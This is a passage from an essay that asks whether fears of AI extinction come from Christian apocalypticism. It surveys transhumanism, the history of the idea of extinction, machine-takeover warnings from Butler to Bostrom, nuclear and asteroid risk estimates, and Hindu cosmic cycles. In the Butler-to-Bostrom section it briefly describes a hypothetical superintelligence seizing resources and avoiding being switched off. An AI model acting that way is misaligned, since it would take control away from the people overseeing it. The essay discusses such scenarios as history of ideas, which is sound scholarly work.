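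The link from transhumanism to AI warnings is well documented. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future on a transhumanist mailing list before he became known for warning about AI. By his own later account, he first wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would know what was right and do it. He changed his mind when he decided that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. He had shared the transhumanists' hope, and he came to expect extinction by rejecting one of its assumptions.

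### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, describe the same circles differently. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Extropianism was an especially optimistic form of transhumanism, and singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

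Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle, with overlapping members and a shared vision of utopia through AI. People often cite them in support of the religious explanation, but the ancestor they put first is the eugenics movement in Britain and America, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the outlook behind much of the effort to build human-level AI is rooted in that movement and retains its prejudices about race, class and disability. Huxley fits this account as well as the religious one, since he was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. He connects transhumanism to the eugenicists as well as to a Jesuit, so a historian can't explain its origins by the Jesuit connection alone.

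Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects to the label and points out that Torres used to be a longtermist. Torres's past may explain why the argument is heated, but it doesn't show that the history is wrong. The article also describes cosmism as nearly the same as extropianism, so the C in the acronym doesn't prove that the other movements came from Fedorov's Russian version. James Hughes, who runs a technology think tank, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the idea from the left in an essay they later discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They think critics have portrayed a varied set of philosophies as a conspiracy, and they want a left-wing futurism instead.

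Gebru and Torres are right that many of the same people turn up in several of the movements they group together. But this overlap doesn't mean that those people got all their beliefs from one source, and many effective altruists joined because they wanted to pay for malaria nets. Members of these movements also disagree about the main question, since some want to build superintelligence quickly while Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it. A shared origin can't explain these opposite conclusions, so a historian would still have to examine their arguments.

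### Moynihan and Torres on the idea of extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, thinks that extinction is not a secular version of apocalypse. An apocalypse gives the end a meaning, because God judges humanity or a new creation follows, and what matters survives somewhere. After extinction, the universe continues without us, and nobody remains for whom it could mean anything. Moynihan finds no such idea of extinction in ancient mythology.

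In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) argues that people long believed that nature could never permanently lose anything valuable. Plato described catastrophes that swept away earlier human societies, but only as part of an endless cycle. The Roman poet Lucretius said that our world might die but that time would remake it. When naturalists began to speculate about human extinction in the 1750s, many still felt sure that humans would appear on Earth again. But in the 1770s the French philosopher d'Holbach, an atheist, wrote that if the Earth perished, our species would disappear with it for good. Moynihan credits this change in thinking to the study of the Earth's past, the study of human populations and the mathematics of probability.

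Löwith's defenders could reply that Revelation without its new heaven and new earth looks a lot like extinction, and that a difference between two ideas doesn't prove that neither came from the other. They could point to *The Last Man*, an 1805 novel by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, which Moynihan lists as the first fiction on human extinction. Grainville was a former priest, and his story of humanity's end includes Adam and the resurrection of the dead. In 1826 Mary Shelley published a novel with the same title in which a plague kills nearly everyone and the rest of nature carries on. The secular idea of extinction may therefore have developed from the Christian apocalypse, at least in fiction. But that can't be its only source, because the naturalists and d'Holbach had discussed extinction decades earlier on other grounds.

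Theologians also play a part in Moynihan's history of the idea of extinction. Around 1100 the Persian Muslim al-Ghazali developed ways of discussing what is logically possible, not just what people have seen happen. Later Christian thinkers, including William of Ockham, imagined worlds without human minds that God could have made, though they were sure he never would. Blumenberg also gives Ockham a large part in the origin of the modern age, because if God could have made any world he liked, people could no longer assume that this one had a reassuring order, and they had to look after themselves. Medieval religion may therefore have helped people conceive of extinction by giving them a way to think about what could happen. But Blumenberg warned that it is too easy to say that one thing is "unthinkable without" another. Moynihan's timeline also includes the arrival in Europe of Hindu-Arabic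 numerals, which later helped people calculate vast spans of time, but that doesn't make AI doom a Hindu idea.

In the history *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres argues that Christianity was an obstacle to the idea that humanity could die out. Christians believed that God had made a complete chain of creatures, from lowest to highest, and wouldn't let a link drop out. They also believed that each person had an immortal soul and that humanity had to survive to play its part in the end times. On Torres's account, extinction became a serious idea in the West only in the nineteenth century, as educated people lost these beliefs and physicists worked out that the Sun and the Earth would eventually become too cold to support life.

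So Torres supports each side in part. Torres's work with Gebru and criticism of transhumanism as a kind of substitute religion support the claim that utopian hopes for AI have a dubious ancestry. Torres's history of extinction gives the other side one of its best arguments, that Christians could hardly have handed down an idea their own beliefs ruled out. These positions are consistent because the hope of paradise can come from religion even if the fear of extinction comes from religion's decline.

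### Machine takeover from Butler to Bostrom

The early warnings about machines are the most direct evidence because their writers gave reasons. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler argued, half in jest, that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would end up ruling us. He expected them to keep us as we keep horses and dogs, not to wipe us out, and he recommended destroying every machine immediately.

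Butler's argument came from Darwin, whom many churchmen at the time regarded as an enemy. Butler did know Christianity very well. His father was a clergyman, his grandfather had been a bishop, and he had given up plans to become a priest himself. He wrote of the future machines that "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them", which sounds like a joke about heaven, but his argument does not depend on the religious language.

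Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave a talk in 1951 called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which had expanded the newspaper letter. This reference documents a link to Butler, not to Revelation. Turing's famous 1950 paper discusses a religious objection to thinking machines, that thinking needs an immortal soul and God gives souls only to humans, but he wasn't much impressed by arguments of this kind.

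Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control systems, warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for us to stop it, so we should be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. He reasoned partly from a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it, and he worried about a military machine that would win a war on points while losing the country. He illustrated the danger with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because his enchanted broom keeps fetching water.

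Of these writers, Wiener provides the best evidence of religious influence. His short 1964 book on where his science touches on religion, *God & Golem, Inc.*, discusses Job, the contest between God and the Devil, and the golem, a clay man that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. But these are mostly stories about making things and playing dangerous games, and Wiener had already described the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose in 1960. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", is closer to the Bible. The robots kill almost everyone, and at the end the last man sends two of them into the world as a new Adam and Eve. The play shows that religious material reached popular stories about machines, but it ends with a new beginning, which the extinction argument lacks.

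I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described recursive self-improvement in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first machine to surpass us at every intellectual task would be the last invention we needed to make, provided it told us how to keep it under control. Good was hopeful at the time and began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon. The journalist James Barrat reports that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and joked that man would probably build a *deus ex machina*, a god from the machine, in his own image. Good made this allusion to Genesis more than thirty years after he published the argument.

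Bostrom brought these ideas into the study of human extinction. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he imagined someone telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. Moynihan credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a very similar example from 2000. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued, without drawing on religion, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

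Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in a journal that transhumanists had founded, which connects him through transhumanism to Huxley, and through Huxley to Teilhard. The ideas in his argument about machines came mainly from a different line, which runs from Darwin through Butler to Turing and Good. The transhumanist connection may help to explain why Bostrom cares so much about what humanity could become, and why he was thinking about superintelligence when most philosophers weren't.

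## How nuclear and asteroid research made extinction a scientific question

Before anyone could estimate the chance of human extinction, naturalists had to accept that species die out at all. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the jaws and teeth of living elephants with those of mammoths from Siberia and showed that the mammoth was a separate species. Some people still hoped that such animals were alive somewhere, and Thomas Jefferson thought explorers might find them in the American West. Cuvier argued that travellers could hardly have overlooked anything so large, and his argument became more convincing as he identified more big fossil animals that nobody had seen alive.

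Cuvier's bones added physical evidence to the changes in philosophy that Moynihan and Torres describe, though they weren't direct evidence about humanity. They let people study extinction as a natural event with causes. In the twentieth century, physicists and astronomers began to calculate whether particular causes could make humans extinct too.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe later said he hadn't believed it "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In August 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin argued against this possibility in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602).

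The danger was fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy, as hydrogen nuclei do in the Sun. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse, heat the air around them and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

The three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air each second with the energy the air would lose. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. The radiation then escapes through the surrounding air. Their "safety factor" was the loss divided by the gain:

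safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out. The lowest safety factor the physicists found was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. At lower temperatures, the air loses thousands of times more energy than it gains, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 LessWrong essay that works through the report.

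That safety factor seems uncomfortably close to 1, but they had deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse and release the most energy possible. The LessWrong essay cites later measurements suggesting that fusion is at most half as likely as they assumed, which by itself would raise the safety factor to more than 3. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and the first test bomb was about 100 million times too weak.

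"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still ended with doubts, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out. It could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning", and it called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Their doubts matter because a calculation can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The full chance of disaster has two parts:

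P(disaster) = P(disaster if the calculation is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at zero, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then one in a million, all of it from the possible mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would not reduce that risk, so someone has to check the result by a different method.

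In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California concluded that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. The oceans would need twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recently cited this episode in a warning about an AI arms race, saying that the Manhattan Project ran its test despite thinking it might ignite the atmosphere. The LessWrong essay objects that the scientists had already settled the question. They probably believed they had, but LA-602 dates from a year after the test, and it's unclear how closely the wartime calculations resembled it. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

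A culture that expects the end of the world might explain why Teller asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, though so might his knowledge of fusion. It doesn't explain why the physicists rejected the possibility, which they did because they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Eight years later, American physicists did get a bomb calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, expecting an explosion of about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and its radio operator died that September.

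Scientists had already considered the global effects of fallout. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, written at Los Alamos, Reines (1947) had estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. After the Bikini tests, the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned the public of the danger in "Man's Peril", a BBC talk broadcast on 23 December 1954. He then sought a joint statement from scientists, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death.

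*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". It cited irradiated fishermen as evidence that fallout travels much further than anyone had supposed. It gave no probability and said that none of the experts thought the worst was certain, but it reported that the people who knew most were the gloomiest.

The manifesto's last lines offer readers a choice between "a new Paradise" and "universal death", the same two outcomes found in much of the talk about AI. These lines are the manifesto's best evidence for a connection to Revelation. But Russell was a well-known atheist who had published *Why I Am Not a Christian*, and his argument depends on how far radioactive dust spreads.

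Hideki Yukawa, the first Japanese Nobel laureate, was one of the eleven people who signed the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned that nuclear war might end the human race. As a boy he had learned the Confucian classics from his grandfather, and he loved the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book, all his life. Like the Chinese readers of Western essays on AI, he found a warning convincing without a Christian upbringing. He also came from the only country that had been attacked with nuclear weapons.

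The manifesto probably overstated the danger of fallout. Wind and rain spread fallout very unevenly, so even a large war would probably not give everyone on Earth a fatal dose. Later fears of extinction from nuclear war were based on a different mechanism.

### Nuclear winter and its critics

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on how nuclear war would affect the climate. They argued that soot from burning cities would rise above the level where rain can wash it out and block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and a group of biologists wrote that they couldn't exclude human extinction.

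The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, so it left out the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with oceans and seasons and found much milder cooling. They concluded that extinction was extremely unlikely, but thought the cold could still ruin harvests and that famine could kill more people than the bombs.

Ben Landau-Taylor goes further in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), saying that activist scientists invented the models to frighten world leaders and that the models have since failed to match observations. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 didn't rise into the stratosphere as some of these scientists had predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 disappeared faster than the models implied.

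The Kuwaiti fires count against the early predictions, but the Canadian fires are mixed evidence. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Pengfei Yu and colleagues found that the Canadian smoke lasted about 40 percent less time than standard calculations suggested. They also found that sunlight heated the smoke and made it rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres, as smoke would have to do to cause a nuclear winter.

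Climate scientists haven't abandoned the hypothesis. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. A group at Los Alamos, modelling a smaller war between India and Pakistan, had found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere than Xia's camp assumes. The main disagreement is about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In August 2026 the Fire Science Show, a podcast for fire engineers, devoted an episode to such questions, including how fires burn in densely built modern cities and whether fires with too little air produce more soot.

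Nuclear winter is now mainly a theory about mass starvation, and few of its defenders expect it to kill everyone. Scientists revised the extinction claim because they built better models, but the public had already absorbed the frightening version.

### Calculating the risk from asteroids

Extinction from an asteroid has a precedent, unlike extinction from nuclear winter. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs vanished. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so the team proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth and that dust from the impact had blocked out the Sun. Geologists later identified the crater, around 200 kilometres wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico.

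The astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated the risk from asteroid impacts in a way that let people compare it with other risks. They published their best-known estimate in *Nature* in 1994, and *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) gives most of the reasoning. They used craters on the Moon, where no rain or rivers wear them away, to estimate how often impacts happen, and checked the result against the number of asteroids that cross the Earth's path. They estimated that an impact would need an energy of 500,000 megatons to ruin harvests worldwide and kill more than a quarter of humanity, and that one this large should hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years.

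A reader can get from there to a personal risk in three steps.

1. The chance of such an impact in any one year is 1 ÷ 500,000, or 0.000002.
2. If it kills a quarter of humanity, a person's chance of dying from one that year is 0.000002 × 0.25, or 1 in 2 million.
3. Over a life of 70 years, that comes to 70 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 29,000.

Chapman and Morrison's published figure was higher, about 1 in 20,000, which would match an impact that killed 36 percent of people instead of 25 percent. Newspapers liked the comparison with flying. Philip Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* reported that a person was as likely to die from an impact as in a plane crash. But plane crashes kill a few hundred people every year, while the asteroid figure is an average over very long periods with no deaths and rare impacts that kill more than a billion people.

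The answer is also inexact, because Morrison and his co-authors thought that the energy needed for a global catastrophe could be ten times lower or higher than their main figure. Estimates based on a table in the Hayden Planetarium's *Coming Attractions* (1997), adapted from Morrison's data, are that such impacts would come roughly every 140,000 years at the lower energy and every 5 million years at the higher one. The lifetime risk would then be between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 290,000. Part of this uncertainty is about how dust would affect the climate, which scientists were modelling in much the same way as nuclear winter.

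None of these figures is the chance of human extinction. Morrison and colleagues thought that an impact just large enough to count as a global catastrophe would probably destabilise civilisation but wouldn't threaten the species. In the Hayden table, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once every 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance in a given century, and some humans might survive even that.

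This research led to a search for asteroids that could hit Earth. At the request of the US House of Representatives, NASA asked a group under Morrison to plan it, and in 1992 the group proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a name taken from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. As Sagan and Ostro described in 1994, the survey would use six telescopes around the world, each with a 2.5-metre mirror, to find and track objects at least a kilometre wide. NASA never built the network as proposed, but astronomers using other telescopes have now found well over 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size. None of those found is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

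This removed most of the risk that Chapman and Morrison had calculated, even though no asteroid was deflected. Their figure was an average over all the asteroids that might exist. Once astronomers know a particular asteroid's path, they can use that instead of the average to judge its risk.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten civilisation. On 27 January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations. The chance rose to 3.1 percent in February, then fell sharply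 as astronomers gathered more observations and ruled out any danger to the Earth.

For a while, the asteroid seemed to have a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon instead. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and NASA now expects it to pass about 13,200 miles from the Moon, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to triple and then fall to zero as observations improve. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that the Earth is on the line. The chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. Once the line has shortened enough to exclude the Earth, the chance falls to zero. If the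 asteroid were going to hit us, the chance would start off in the same way but keep rising to 100 percent.

### From asteroids to AI

By the 1990s, a few writers were listing natural and man-made dangers together. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie did so in *The End of the World* (1996), which covers nuclear war, disease, asteroids and intelligent machines. He estimated that humanity has about a 30 percent chance of dying out within five centuries. Nick Bostrom made a similar list in his 2002 paper and wrote that it would be a mistake to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave our civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100.

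All three adopted the asteroid researchers' approach. They treated the end of humanity as one possible event among others, considered what could cause it, and compared the causes by how likely and how bad they were. Asteroid research is a much better documented source for the study of AI extinction than the Book of Revelation. But all three had far less data to calculate with than the asteroid researchers did.

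Leslie's number also depended on the "doomsday argument", which has no equivalent in asteroid research. The argument starts from a person's place in the order of all human births, of which there have been about 100 billion so far. If humanity lasts for millions of years with a huge population, we are among the earliest humans, whereas if it ends soon, our place is fairly ordinary. Leslie concluded that we should raise our estimate of the chance that humanity will end soon. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reasoning works, and even if it does, it doesn't show that AI would be the cause.

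Chapman and Morrison could use crater counts to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there are no known cases of superhuman AI from which to calculate how often it causes extinction. Multiplying the chances of the four premises in the AI argument is the same sort of arithmetic as theirs, but each number is a judgement about something that has never happened. When Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20 percent, he is reporting how worried he is after thinking about it, and his figure can't be checked against a record of similar cases.

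Scientists can sometimes assess a danger without a record of past cases. LA-602 used what was known about the forces between nuclei to set a limit on what could happen, though nobody had ever seen an atmosphere burn. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. AI researchers have no theory of machine goals as reliable as the physics of nuclei, and no natural process has already tested what they are building. The closest precedent is probably the rise of our own species, which was bad for many other large animals, but that is a single case, and humans, unlike AI, were not designed.

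Our survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. As one commenter on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes, people can only look back on a record of survival if they survived. They would see that record whether their planet had been safe or just lucky.

Landau-Taylor is scornful of using surveys and models to fill the gap. He thinks researchers' guesses about when superhuman AI will arrive give us no information about when it will, however impressive the graphs look. He has a point about false precision. But if we can't calculate the probability of extinction, we can't calculate that it is low either, and we shouldn't assure people that it won't happen.

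### Whether technological doom is a Western habit

Landau-Taylor thinks such fears come from a recurring appetite in the modern West for stories in which technology destroys civilisation. He dates this appetite to the First World War. He mostly rejects Christian millenarianism as a source, because its followers expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. He also finds no widespread fear of technological doom during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s, intellectuals worried that Britain would run out of coal, but the public took little notice.

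After 1918 the fear was widespread. Stanley Baldwin, the former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by aircraft. Landau-Taylor traces the fear from there through nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI. Each time, he says, careful thinkers describe something that could happen in principle, others argue that it will happen soon, activists and journalists drop the qualifications, and people lose interest after twenty or thirty years.

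If Landau-Taylor is right, the cultural-origins claim is half wrong, because the fear would be Western but would come from the First World War, not scripture. His date is open to question, since H. G. Wells had already imagined air war bringing down civilisation in his 1908 novel *The War in the Air*, though a novel is weaker evidence than a panic in Parliament. T. A. Rickard, whom Landau-Taylor cites, also used biblical language. His 1932 book on metals warned about modern weapons with allusions to Daniel, Nineveh and the Gadarene swine, a herd that rushes to its death in the Gospels. Christianity may have given people a language for a fear that they got from the war.

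The larger problem is that Landau-Taylor asks whether the pattern belongs to all technological civilisations or only to the modern West, then takes his examples from Europe and America. Japan is an obvious place to check. On 15 August 1945, nine days after Hiroshima, Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender on the radio and warned that further fighting could lead to "the total extinction of human civilization". His advisers had a motive to use such language, because it made defeat sound like a service to mankind, but they evidently expected Japanese listeners to understand it. After the Lucky Dragon incident, Japanese campaigners collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons. The first *Godzilla* film, released in November 1954, showed hydrogen bomb tests waking a monster that destroys Tokyo.

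Japan was by then an industrial country that had borrowed a great deal from the West, as Landau-Taylor could reply, but that reply would make the habit he attributes to the West a habit of industrial countries. Japan also had a reason for fear similar to the one he gives for Europe after 1918, because its people had just seen what new weapons could do.

China's space agency plans to crash a spacecraft into a small asteroid to practise changing its path, as NASA did in 2022, and a Chinese government agency advertised planetary defence jobs while the asteroid 2024 YR4 was in the news. This shows that Chinese officials can take a rare, calculated danger seriously without a Christian tradition. This evidence is less relevant to Landau-Taylor's theory, because an asteroid isn't a technology and human pride doesn't cause it to hit Earth.

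Mao Zedong, unlike Russell, played down the danger of nuclear weapons. In January 1955 he told the Finnish ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the whole Earth, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system. China had no bomb at the time, and Mao didn't want to look frightened of those who did. Less than six months later, Yukawa, who like Mao had studied the Confucian classics as a boy, signed Russell's warning of universal death.

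## Decline and destruction of the world in Hindu traditions

Hindu scriptures describe the end of the world in detail, and in them the world ends many times. The main accounts are in the *Mahabharata*, an epic about a war between two branches of a royal family, and in the Puranas, long sacred works about gods, kings and the history of the universe. One of the most orderly Puranas is *The Viṣṇu Purāṇa*, which is about the god Vishnu. Taylor (2021), who translated it into English, guesses that it reached its present length in the fourth or fifth century CE.

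So the simplest version of the absence claim, that Hindus have no concept of the world's destruction, is false. It's harder to say whether Hindu ideas could lead anyone to expect the end soon.

### The four ages and Kalki

Hindu texts divide time into four ages, or yugas, each shorter and worse than the one before. People are virtuous in the Krita age, but most of that virtue has gone by the Kali age, which is our own. The Kali age takes its name from the losing throw at dice, not from the goddess Kali. *The Purānic Divisions of Time* (Wilkins, 1900) gives the lengths of the ages in divine years. A day for the gods lasts a year for us, so a divine year is 360 human years.

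| Age | Divine years | Human years |
|---|---|---|
| Krita | 4,800 | 1,728,000 |
| Treta | 3,600 | 1,296,000 |
| Dvapara | 2,400 | 864,000 |
| Kali | 1,200 | 432,000 |
| Whole cycle | 12,000 | 4,320,000 |

After the Kali age, the Krita age begins again. A thousand of these cycles make one day of Brahma, the creator god. His day lasts 4.32 billion years, and his night is just as long.

The Vishnu Purana gives the length of the Kali age as 360,000 human years in one verse and 1,200 divine years in the next. Wisdom Library's *The Vishnu Purana* explains that these figures seem to conflict because every age has a twilight before and after it, which only the second figure includes. The Kali age proper lasts 1,000 divine years, or 360,000 human years, and its two twilights, of 100 divine years each, together add 72,000 human years.

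Much of what the Vishnu Purana predicts for the Kali age sounds like an older person's complaints about the present. Wealth will be the only measure of virtue, kings will rob their subjects on the pretext of taxing them, and people will honour their in-laws more than their parents. Later, people will flee from greedy rulers to hidden mountain valleys, wear bark, and live on roots and berries, and nobody will live past 23.

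Vishnu will then come to earth as Kalki, the avatar, or bodily form, who ends the age. He will be the son of the chief brahmin, or priest, in the village of Shambala. He will kill the barbarians and robbers "whose thoughts and deeds are evil", and the survivors, their minds now pure, will be the seeds of a new humanity. In SriPedia's translation, *Mahabharata, Book 3*, Kalki also gives the earth to the brahmins at a great horse sacrifice and then retires to a forest.

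The story of Kalki resembles the Book of Revelation more than Yudkowsky and Soares's account of AI does. Kalki separates the good from the wicked and leaves a righteous remnant, a better world follows, and nobody can stop him from coming. The main difference is that he is not expected soon. In later Hindu art he also rides a white horse, as Christ does in Revelation.

### How a world dissolves

Part of humanity survives when Kalki ends an age, but nobody on earth survives the end of a day of Brahma. In the Vishnu Purana, this destruction begins with a hundred-year drought that kills every living thing on earth. Vishnu, in the form of the fierce god Rudra, drinks the rivers and seas, and the water feeds the sun's rays until they become seven suns, which burn the earth, the heavens and the realms below the ground. Clouds as big as cities then put out the fire and rain for more than a century,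 until only one dark ocean is left. Vishnu sleeps on it for Brahma's night, then wakes and makes the world again.

The Hindu word for such an event is *pralaya*, or dissolution, and the Vishnu Purana describes two other kinds. In one, at the end of Brahma's life, which lasts about 311 trillion human years by the usual reckoning, even the elements disappear. Earth loses its scent and dissolves into water, water loses its taste and turns into fire, fire turns into air, and air into space, until everything has gone back into Vishnu. The Purana uses the name "final dissolution" only for the other kind, a soul's release from the cycle of death and rebirth, which a person can reach before the world ends.

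The *Mahabharata* is less consistent about when the destruction comes. Krishnakosh's *Mahabharata Vana Parva Chapter 187:2* places universal destruction at the end of a day of Brahma, which lasts a thousand cycles. But in Krishnakosh's *Mahabharata Vana Parva Chapter 189:5*, the sun rises with six others at the end of a single age, along with meteors, fires and failed crops. In *The Mahabharata and the Yugas*, Gonzalez-Reimann argues that traditional commentators and modern scholars have read the fully developed theory of the Puranas back into the older epic. If he is right, the vast, regular calendar is one stage in the history of Hindu thought, and the end of an age was once much less precisely fixed.

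A defender of the absence claim could correctly reply that none of this is extinction, because a new world always follows. That is a good reason not to treat the seven suns as an ancient version of the AI catastrophe argument. But a new world follows in Revelation too. The Christian new world lasts forever, whereas the Hindu one will decline and burn like the last. It isn't obvious why people who expect an eternal paradise should be more afraid of AI than people who expect the world to be destroyed again.

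### A catastrophe 427,000 years away

Hindu astronomers put the start of the Kali age in 3102 BCE, and the Vishnu Purana says it began on the day Krishna, another of Vishnu's avatars, left the earth. As of 2026, the age has lasted 5,127 years (3,102 + 2,026 − 1, because the calendar has no year zero).

5,127 ÷ 432,000 = 0.0119, or about 1.2 percent

The Kali age has 426,873 years left, and only about 1 percent of it has passed.

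The end of the Kali age is so far away that it gives a believer no reason to hurry. Chapman and Morrison's figure of 500,000 years between asteroid catastrophes is similar, but it is an average, so an impact could come next year. The Kali age ends at a set time, so a believer who trusts the schedule can rule out its ending next year.

The schedule of ages might even make human extinction seem impossible, since Kalki needs survivors to start humanity again. Torres found a similar obstacle to believing in extinction in Christianity. A devout person in either religion could reason that AI won't kill everyone because scripture foretells a different future. That reasoning wouldn't rule out a disaster that kills most people, which the Vishnu Purana more or less predicts.

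In one story in the Vishnu Purana, the sage Vyasa surprises some visitors by coming up from his bath in the Ganges and shouting that the Kali age is the best of all. He explains that religious merit that took ten years to earn in the Krita age can now be earned in a day. The story gives people a reason to worship Vishnu without delay, but no reason to try to prevent the decline.

The end wasn't always so distant, however. The *Mahabharata* gives the Kali age 1,200 years, including the twilights, and many scholars think these were originally ordinary human years. An age of that length starting in 3102 BCE would have ended in 1902 BCE. An essay from the Matheson Trust suggests that people lengthened the ages because the old figures looked too small in a country with so much astronomy. The Indian nationalist leader and scholar Bal Gangadhar Tilak thought the Puranas' writers couldn't believe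 that the Kali age was already over, so they reinterpreted its years as divine years, which made it 360 times longer.

If Tilak is right, the long calendar was a response to a prophecy that had failed or was about to fail. His starting date of 3102 BCE may be a problem, because astronomers probably calculated it long after the epic took shape. Anyone who wants an earlier end can undo the multiplication. *The End of the Kali Yuga in 2025*, a web article that includes Tilak's comments, returns to a shorter cycle of 24,000 years and has the age end in 2025. That year has passed with no noticeable sign that the Krita age has begun.

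### Cyclical and linear time

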